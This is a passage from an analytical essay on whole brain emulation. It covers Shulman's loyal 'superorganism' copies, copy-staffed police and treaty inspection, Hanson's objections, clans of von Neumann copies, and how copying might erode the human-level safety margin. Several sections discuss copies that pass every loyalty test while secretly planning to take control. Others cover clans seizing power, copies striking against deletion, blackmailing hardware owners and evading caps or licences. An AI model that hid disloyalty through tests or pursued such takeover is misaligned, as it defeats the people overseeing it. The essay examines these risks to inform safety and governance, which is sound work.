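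A country could ban the practice, but Shulman thought it might then fall behind one that didn't. He allowed that emulation economies might double in size every few weeks, fast enough for one country to gain the power to disarm the rest. This argument is weak for the first emulations, because workers who run at human speed and cost 200 times as much as people would not produce such growth.

Shulman described a war between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. For each individual, that means a 90 percent chance of death. Shulman argued that the superorganisms would see such losses as no worse than everyday deletion, because they could soon replace them on new hardware.

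The example leaves out other countries. If three powers start with equal hardware and one loses 90 percent of its own destroying another, the third then has ten times as much as the attacker. Chip factories and power stations also take years to rebuild. Even if a superorganism did not mourn its members, it would still have good reason to fear becoming weak.

### Uniform police and treaty inspectors

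Shulman's political argument begins with a saved state whose loyalties the project has tested. A government could copy that state to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before its opinions could drift. He imagined as many as one such copy for each of the other residents. This force could prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction and protect a liberal constitution, or maintain a permanent tyranny.

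Running one copy for each resident of a country of 10 million would take about 5,000 times the world's 2026 stock of AI chips, at the central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation. Even at the unrealistic minimum of one bit per synapse, it would take nearly 70 times that stock. A ruler could get some of the benefit from a few hundred copies in senior posts, but would still need human officers and soldiers to carry out the copies' orders.

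Treaty inspection might need far fewer copies. In Shulman's scheme, two distrustful countries each contribute copies from their own ruling clan to a joint team. The team works inside a program that both countries can examine, and every member can raise the alarm independently. Members may send only short, public messages, so nobody can hide a code in them. The countries regularly return the team to an earlier saved state so it can't use what it has learned to help plan an attack.

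That last step solves a problem with human inspectors, whom a country may refuse for fear of what they will remember. But the team can check only the places and machines it knows about, so it would need another way to find a secret laboratory.

Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single body that makes decisions for the whole world. This would increase the risk of permanent rule by a group with bad values, but reduce the risk of unrestrained competition gradually eliminating whatever humans value.

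### Hanson's objections

Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), grants that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, but perhaps not much better. He pointed out that successful species and organisations often enforce shared values on a small scale but do so much less on a large scale. Even creatures with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly. The AI agents at Cursor support his view, since they had no rival aims but still built three packages for the same part of a database.

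Hanson also doubted that values are a small, separate part of a mind that can stay fixed while the rest adapts. Frequent resets would avoid this difficulty, but he objected that a group restarted from one version innovates less because it cannot merge what its copies learn. This is a serious drawback for a laboratory but matters less for routine police work, though a detective who restarts every morning would have to follow a long investigation from notes.

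Resets create a military weakness too. An enemy who finds a trick that fools one copy can use it on all of them, and again the next day, after a reset has erased their memory of it. If the enemy stole the saved state, it could test deceptions on its own copy until one worked.

Hanson also argues, more speculatively, that evolution has already fitted people for loyal teams, so making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility. But a project could simply choose an unusually loyal person, and would then lose only whatever ability it gave up by choosing from a smaller pool.

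Hanson's most practical objection is that property rights and contracts could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation would agree that the copy will start with certain resources and die when it can no longer pay for hardware. This would select somewhat for people who accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thought they would need much less devotion than members of a superorganism.

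This argument is convincing for firms, because a court can enforce the contract. It is less convincing for armies and police forces. If copies of one person staff the bodies that enforce the law, nobody outside the clan may be able to make them keep their contracts.

### Would copies accept deletion and stay loyal?

Shulman thought many people's views about survival would allow them to accept deletion. He cited the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters is the continuity of memories and character rather than personal identity. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. A person with the first view might see the deletion of a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion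 for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

As Shulman notes, the survey asked about a single successor, whereas a copy facing deletion has to take comfort in the survival of other copies who will never remember her day. It is also easier to agree with a philosophical argument than to act on it ten minutes before being deleted.

A project needs only one able person who is willing, though, and it could test a candidate's willingness by running trial copies up to their deletion deadline. Hanson expects most emulations to be spurs, which accept being ended after a short task, so he and Shulman disagree less about whether copies would accept this than about whether they would need a common cause to do so. Deletion after a year would be much harder to accept, because the copy would lose a year of memories and friendships. The copies most willing to be deleted would therefore tend to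 be those who had learned least.

Loyalty is harder to test than willingness to be deleted. Suppose a person who passes every test still has a 1 percent chance of being secretly disloyal. Among 1,000 separately recruited officers, about ten would be disloyal, and the other 990 could stop them. With 1,000 copies of one officer, there is a 99 percent chance that none are disloyal and a 1 percent chance that all of them are.

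More trials might not reduce that 1 percent. An ambitious officer might decide before the scan to obey until her copies controlled the police, and every test copy would behave well for the same reason. Inspecting the software would not help, because nobody can yet read an intention from a list of synapses.

### A clan of von Neumanns

Some writers think that copies of a brilliant enough person could take power without special arrangements for loyalty. Their usual example is John von Neumann, a mathematician who contributed to quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers. In *Modest Superintelligences*, Wei Dai (2012) proposed 10 billion emulations of him, each running at ten times human speed, as a superintelligence that requires no runaway self-improvement. Even at human speed, running these emulations would take 5 million times the world's 2026 stock of AI chips.

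A reader objected that universities already have plenty of brilliant people. Wei Dai answered that his intuition was that 10,000 copies of the ablest person would achieve much more than the 10,000 ablest people, partly because ability falls off so steeply below the top. He added that if he was wrong, he would be happy to start with the 10,000 people. Under the earlier assumptions about portable ability, the best 10,000 scientists would average about 44 percent of the best one's output, but they already exist and have far more varied opinions.

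A LessWrong comment on Kaufman's post, apparently also by Wei Dai, makes the stronger claim that a clan of von Neumann copies might take over the world. Hanson had argued that cooperation within a clan would have limited effects, because a group of similar people gives up the benefits of specialisation. The commenter replies that each copy could spend a few months reading about one field and practising it. The clan could then beat the leading specialists in every field and would have little need for outsiders, except perhaps investors at the start.

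A few months of study seems too little for a copy to surpass the best specialists. Suppose von Neumann was a one-in-a-billion talent on the scale used for physicists, and a copy that moved into biology kept half of his portable advantage. The copy would do the work of about 3.5 average biologists, roughly the same as a one-in-a-thousand biologist and half as much as a one-in-a-million one. A clan with 1,000 such copies in 1,000 fields would be very capable, but it would still gain by working with the best outsiders.

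The copies would also have von Neumann's limits. *On John von Neumann* quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had never known a quicker mind but thought Einstein's was deeper and more original. Von Neumann's second wife wrote that he had an "almost primitive lack of ability to handle his emotions", according to Physics World's *Brilliant polymath, troubled person*. A clan that needed a gifted diplomat might have to recruit someone other than a copy, though a private memoir doesn't show that von Neumann was unpersuasive in public.

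The clan would depend most on whoever owned its hardware. At the 2026 estimate, computing for 1,000 copies would cost about $350 billion a year, far more than they could earn, and the owner could pause them at any time. At the $40 an hour projected for 2048, it would cost about $350 million a year, which they could plausibly pay from their own earnings. They would still need other people to make their chips and supply their electricity, unless they had bought or seized those industries.

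Rivals would probably have clans of their own. By the earlier estimates, copies of the second-best candidate might be only 3 to 13 percent less productive, so a rival with twice the hardware could more than make up the difference. Wei Dai wrote that without an intelligence explosion, a project needs an "insurmountable lead", since otherwise it merely sets off a race. Hanson expected a lead of about a year, which would hardly be insurmountable.

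A large clan would also be hard to hide. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so one emulation running on 20,000 chips could use up to 14 megawatts. A thousand emulations could use 14 gigawatts, about the output of 14 large nuclear reactors. A rival could look for the power lines and cooling equipment, or notice that half the world's AI chips had gone to one customer. Five copies in a data centre the size of Colossus would be much easier to pass off as ordinary AI work.

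## Whether copying removes the safety margin of a human-level start

The safety margin is the period in which people can still match the new minds and correct mistakes. Copying could shorten it even if the copies run at human speed and none is cleverer than the original.

### The case for a gentle start

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists three "putative" advantages of emulation over AI built from scratch. First, people would understand an emulation's abilities better, because they have long experience of human minds. Second, the emulation would inherit human motives. Third, the takeoff, the passage from human-level to far superhuman machines, might be slower. Emulation uses computers less efficiently than AI could, which might leave less spare hardware for a sudden expansion. An AI might also combine all the available machines into one giant intellect, while emulations would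 surpass humanity only in speed and numbers.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains why Bostrom doubted all three. Knowing what a person can do doesn't tell us how she would respond to changes in her brain. Humans are often not very nice. It also isn't clear why an emulation takeoff would be slower.

Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, was more hopeful in a talk based on joint work with Shulman. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, called emulations a "relatively known quantity" and argued that people could therefore prepare much of the safety work in advance. *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a mailing-list message from 2011, similarly calls human motivation messy and unreliable but "a fairly known factor". The view was popular at the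 time. In an informal poll at a 2009 conference workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach general AI, according to Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*

The argument for a human-level start is strongest on recovery from mistakes. Friends and colleagues have known the emulated physicist for decades. If her emulation still turns out to be disturbed or hostile, it can do about as much harm as one clever person with the same access. The operators can stop it, correct the software and restart from the saved state. After a mistake with the first superhuman AI, there might be no second attempt.

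Even so, the best guess of participants at a two-day workshop in 2011 was that nobody should speed up emulation technology. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* quotes the workshop's findings, as reported by Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser. The participants gave humanity a roughly 14 percent chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first, but the deciding concern was that speeding up emulation would probably bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare.

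Salamon also denied that the world could stay at the emulation stage. If human researchers can design general AI, emulated ones can design it faster. Bostrom similarly counted two dangerous transitions, one to emulation and another to AI, whose risks add up. The safety margin therefore has to last long enough for people to deal with whatever the emulations build.

The safety margin of a human-level start exists only if people understand each mind, have time to respond before the group moves too fast for human institutions, and are strong enough to correct the group if it goes wrong. Copying affects these three conditions very differently.

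### Understanding the copies and their work

Copying the physicist preserves the part of the safety margin that comes from her having a human mind. The thousandth copy has the same kind of mind as the first. Colleagues can interview her, psychologists can test her, and her papers are ones a very good physicist could have written.

Keeping up with the group is harder, and people who understand every copy might still have no idea what the group is doing. If each of 1,000 copies writes 2,000 words a day, they produce 2 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words a day, so the laboratory would need 17 full-time readers who know enough physics to follow the work. Ten million copies would need about 170,000 such readers. The copies could check one another, but they would share blind spots, and a supervisor worried about their loyalty could not rely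 on their checks.

Faster running speed would be a separate threat to the margin, since people might then be unable to keep up with even one emulation.

### Two thousand copies or ten million

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* describes a hard takeoff as one in which an AI becomes dominant before humans have time to react properly. The parallel exponent λ gives a rough idea of how much of that time a group of copies would take away. If n copies join L existing researchers, and each copy does the work of k average researchers, effective research effort is multiplied by

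(1 + kn/L)^λ

Suppose the world has 10 million researchers and each copy does the work of 3 to 10 of them. The table compares 2,000 costly copies with 10 million copies that appear within a year.

| Copies | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Up by 0.015 to 0.05% | Up by 0.03 to 0.1% | Up by 0.06 to 0.2% |
| 10 million | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 2 to 3.3 times | 4 to 11 times |

At the working value of 0.5, the 2,000 copies would bring a decade's progress forward by one to four days. The 10 million would produce the same progress in three to five years. During the two years spent drafting and passing a law, technology would then advance as much as it otherwise would in four to seven years. Legislators would find it very hard to keep up, but they would still have time to act.

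The 40 million AI chips of 2026 could run either 2,000 emulations that need 20,000 chips each or 10 million that need four each. The hardware needed per emulation therefore determines which scenario happens. It differs 5,000-fold between the two, while raising λ from 0.25 to 1 changes the result for 10 million copies by a factor of six at most.

Four of today's chips have far too little memory for a brain, even at one bit per synapse. Building more of the same chips would not be feasible either, because 10 million emulations at 20,000 chips each would draw up to 140 terawatts, about seven times the power humanity uses from all sources. The larger scenario therefore requires much better hardware or far more compact emulations.

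If the first emulation works at a date between those two, the speedup also falls between them. For example, if it works in 2048 and memory has kept getting cheaper, the same spending might support 2 million copies. With λ at 0.5, they would make research worldwide 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast.

These averages assume that the copies spread across all of research, but an owner could put them all in one field. Two thousand copies in a specialty of 1,000 people would make it advance 2.6 to 4.6 times as fast. Ten million in a field of 10,000 would make it advance 55 to 100 times as fast, enough for more than a century of progress in two years. The parallel ceiling would probably prevent much of that. If the field could usefully employ the equivalent of only a million average researchers, it would advance 10 times as fast. But a tenfold speedup in weapons design or AI could use up the safety margin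 while most other research continued at close to its usual pace.

Copies could also work on safety. If they speed up AI research and AI safety research by the same factor, safety researchers get as much done before a dangerous AI appears as they would have without copies. Only people and institutions that still work at the old pace lose time. In the discussion of the workshop report, one commenter argued that both careless and careful projects would gain researchers, so the careful projects would have to develop emulations first. Another replied that a group that dominated emulation would have no urgent reason to build AI and could stop to think.

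Salamon's hope for extra time depended on speed. If a country were four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb, and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of their own time to design safety measures. If they ran at human speed, they would have only four. The country could assign thousands of copies to the problem, but that would do little to shorten any step that takes one mind years of consecutive thought.

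### Who can switch the copies off

At first, people would keep most of their strength relative to the copies, because whoever owns the hardware can pause it. But that protects everyone else only from the copies acting alone. If the owner is a government that wants to dominate its neighbours, the copies make it stronger, and the neighbours cannot pause the hardware.

An owner also has to be willing to use the switch, and might lose that willingness long before losing the ability to stop the copies. Renting all 40 million chips costs $80 million an hour in both scenarios. If an average researcher earns $200 an hour, 2,000 copies do work worth $1.2 million to $4 million an hour, so pausing them saves a lot of money. At the same wage, ten million copies would do work worth $6 billion to $20 billion an hour. Competition would greatly reduce those figures, but pausing the copies could still be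 ruinous, especially once hospitals and power companies depended on their work.

The copies might have some power by then. Ten million copies of a few people could strike together, and threatening to delete them would hardly frighten a superorganism whose members accept deletion.

### How much warning high costs would give

Shulman objects that a human-level start would not be gentle, because the emulations as a group would be superhuman before anyone had improved a single mind. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he argued that once emulations cost less than skilled people, the available workforce would vastly exceed the world's AI and neuroscience communities in numbers, average intelligence and knowledge. He expected this workforce to be equivalent to "tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns" after it made its first improvements to the software.

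If emulations were that cheap, he would probably be right that human-level minds offer little protection. The best reply is that they would not be cheap at first. An emulation that costs 200 times as much as a human researcher would attract enormous attention without replacing anybody. If memory prices kept falling at their past rate, emulations would take about 17 years to cost the same as human researchers. Governments could use those years to decide who may run copies, what rights copies have, and who is liable for what they do.

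Bostrom also expected more warning before emulation than before AI, because emulation needs large scanning facilities, image-processing software and detailed neural models, while a breakthrough in AI might need only a new idea.

But the costly stage might never happen. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that Bostrom thought the amount of warning would depend on which technology matured last. If the learning rules come last, the first useful emulation may already be cheap. *Superintelligence 27* suggests that an emulation takeoff could be the faster kind, because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress. One possible reason is that a brain model that cannot form memories is useless as a researcher, but correcting a single mistake might turn it into a good one.

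High costs are therefore a good safeguard if the first emulation arrives within the next few years, but a poor one if it arrives in the late 2040s. Most forecasts are closer to the later date.

### Whether emulated people would be safer than AI

djbinder's 2026 estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation is part of a broader argument that emulation would do little for safety, partly because emulations might not be trustworthy. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all affect how people learn or feel, and a small variation in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore behave like someone who is drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy after waking up as software, with her body dead and a thousand duplicates at work.

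djbinder adds that engineers can see much more of what happens inside an AI model and will have put far more effort into testing it. That comparison depends on how well the tests work, and methods for checking AI are still imperfect. A person also has a record of how she behaved over decades, including when she thought nobody was watching. But the record describes her life as a human being, so it is weaker evidence about how she would behave as an emulation.

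The other part concerns cost. An AI model uses about 3,000 output tokens to write a 2,000-word memo, which cost 3 to 9 cents at the prices djbinder uses, $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation that spent three hours on the memo would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. djbinder concludes that emulations would matter only for tasks that specifically require a human, and probably only if countries had agreed to stop developing AI for long enough to build them. djbinder estimates a 10 percent chance that copies of trusted people would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10 percent chance that world politics would allow such a halt, or 1 percent for both.

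If this is right, copying emulations would remove little of the safety margin, because AI would already have used it up. Emulation could not restore it either. The objection seems strong as long as emulations remain expensive and AI keeps improving, and both seem likely for at least the next decade.

### The danger before the first emulation

Research on emulation might also make AI more dangerous before any emulation works. Bostrom worried that a push for emulation would instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing a particular person. Eth (2017) notes that Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI less safe than either emulation or AI built from scratch. It would be messier than a system engineered from the start and would not have human motives by default.

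The LessWrong essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes this further. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers will learn to reproduce some of the brain's abilities long before they can reproduce all of them.
2. A partial emulation that contains something powerful, such as the way neurons learn, will be useful to AI developers, who are well equipped to exploit it.
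3. The parts of the brain that make someone capable are not the same as the parts that make her decent, so developers could get the first without the second.
4. Emulation research therefore does harm until it succeeds completely, and most projects will stop somewhere short of that.

The essay also warns against using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model. The result might act like the original person for 30 seconds, then behave less and less like her as its artificial learning rules took over. A secret project might keep its partial results from AI developers, but the essay considers it implausible that a project of the necessary size could prevent leaks.

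Salamon had recognised the problem too. She said that the three main inputs to emulation (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) would also speed up brain-like AI. Participants in an earlier discussion described by the Foresight Institute raised the same concern but reached no consensus.

The record so far suggests that brain research has only a small effect on AI progress. djbinder attributes perhaps 5 percent of the major ideas in AI over the past 15 years to neuroscience, and almost none in the past five. He estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner. The essay replies that AI developers have taken little from emulation research because it hasn't yet produced much worth taking. A commenter who mostly agreed with the essay still thought that mapping the wiring of whole brains would do more good than harm.

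A wiring map alone is probably of little use to an AI company, but the rules by which a brain learns might be valuable. Unfortunately, a copied researcher wouldn't work without those rules. The danger is probably smaller now than when Bostrom wrote, though, since AI has come so far with so little help from neuroscience.

### Limits on copying, and how they could fail

A government could cap the number of copies. With λ at 0.5, a cap of 210,000 to 700,000 copies would keep research worldwide from speeding up by more than 10 percent, but holding a single field of 1,000 people to the same limit would require a cap of 21 to 70. The government would therefore have to restrict what the copies work on as well as how many there are. That restriction would be hard to enforce, because a copied physicist could easily think about weapons while officially studying turbulence.

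To enforce a cap, inspectors would also have to find the copies, which would be easiest while copies were too expensive to be much of a threat. A thousand undeclared emulations would be hard to miss if each needed 20,000 chips, but at four chips each they would use less than 3 megawatts and fit in a small data centre.

Licensing hardware avoids the need to count minds. Anyone who owned a large cluster would need permission to run emulations on it, and inspectors could check what the machines were doing. But a licence for a fixed number of chips allows more copies every time the software improves. The secretive project that Shulman imagined could also blackmail or threaten the owners of server farms into letting it use their machines. Licensing would also do little to constrain a government that had nationalised the technology, because it would issue its own licences.

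Someone could also get around a licence by stealing an emulation, though this would be difficult at first. Copying a saved state of 3.5 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 32 days, and somebody might notice. Copying a state compressed to one bit per synapse would take less than five hours.

Choosing varied originals would protect against a single bad choice. Salamon suggested using what psychologists know about people to select candidates in advance, and designing institutions that give emulations good reasons to behave well. Suppose again that each candidate has a 1 percent chance of being secretly disloyal. If every copy comes from a single original, there is also a 1 percent chance that every copy is disloyal. With ten originals whose loyalties are independent, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 10 percent, but the chance that six or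 more are disloyal is about one in 5 billion.

Emulations of ten different people might not be independent. The same officials would choose all ten, perhaps for the same kind of obedience, and the emulations would wake up in the same strange situation with the same grievances. They would also run on the same software. If its learning rules made people slightly reckless, all ten would be affected, however different the originals were.

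Staged release would catch some of these faults. A project could start with one copy and multiply the number by ten every six months, as long as the existing copies passed their tests. It would reach 1,000 copies after a year and a half and 10 million after three and a half years. But if the copies ran at human speed, a fault that takes two years to appear would go undetected until the project had 10,000 copies with the same fault, unless it made the stages longer.

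Competition would discourage caution. Bostrom describes a race between equally capable AI teams in which the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so every team has a reason to take none. Larger differences in ability weaken that pressure. A project with the one-year lead that Hanson expected could go through two six-month stages and reach 100 copies before a rival started its first emulation. If the rival skipped the stages and had enough hardware, it could overtake the leader on the day it started.

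Small trials also cannot reveal faults that appear only in large groups. The teams of AI agents that overlooked dangers did so partly because each member left the problem to somebody else, which a single copy cannot do. The project would have to test whole teams at each stage, and even then it might have to run 10,000 copies to learn how 10,000 behave.
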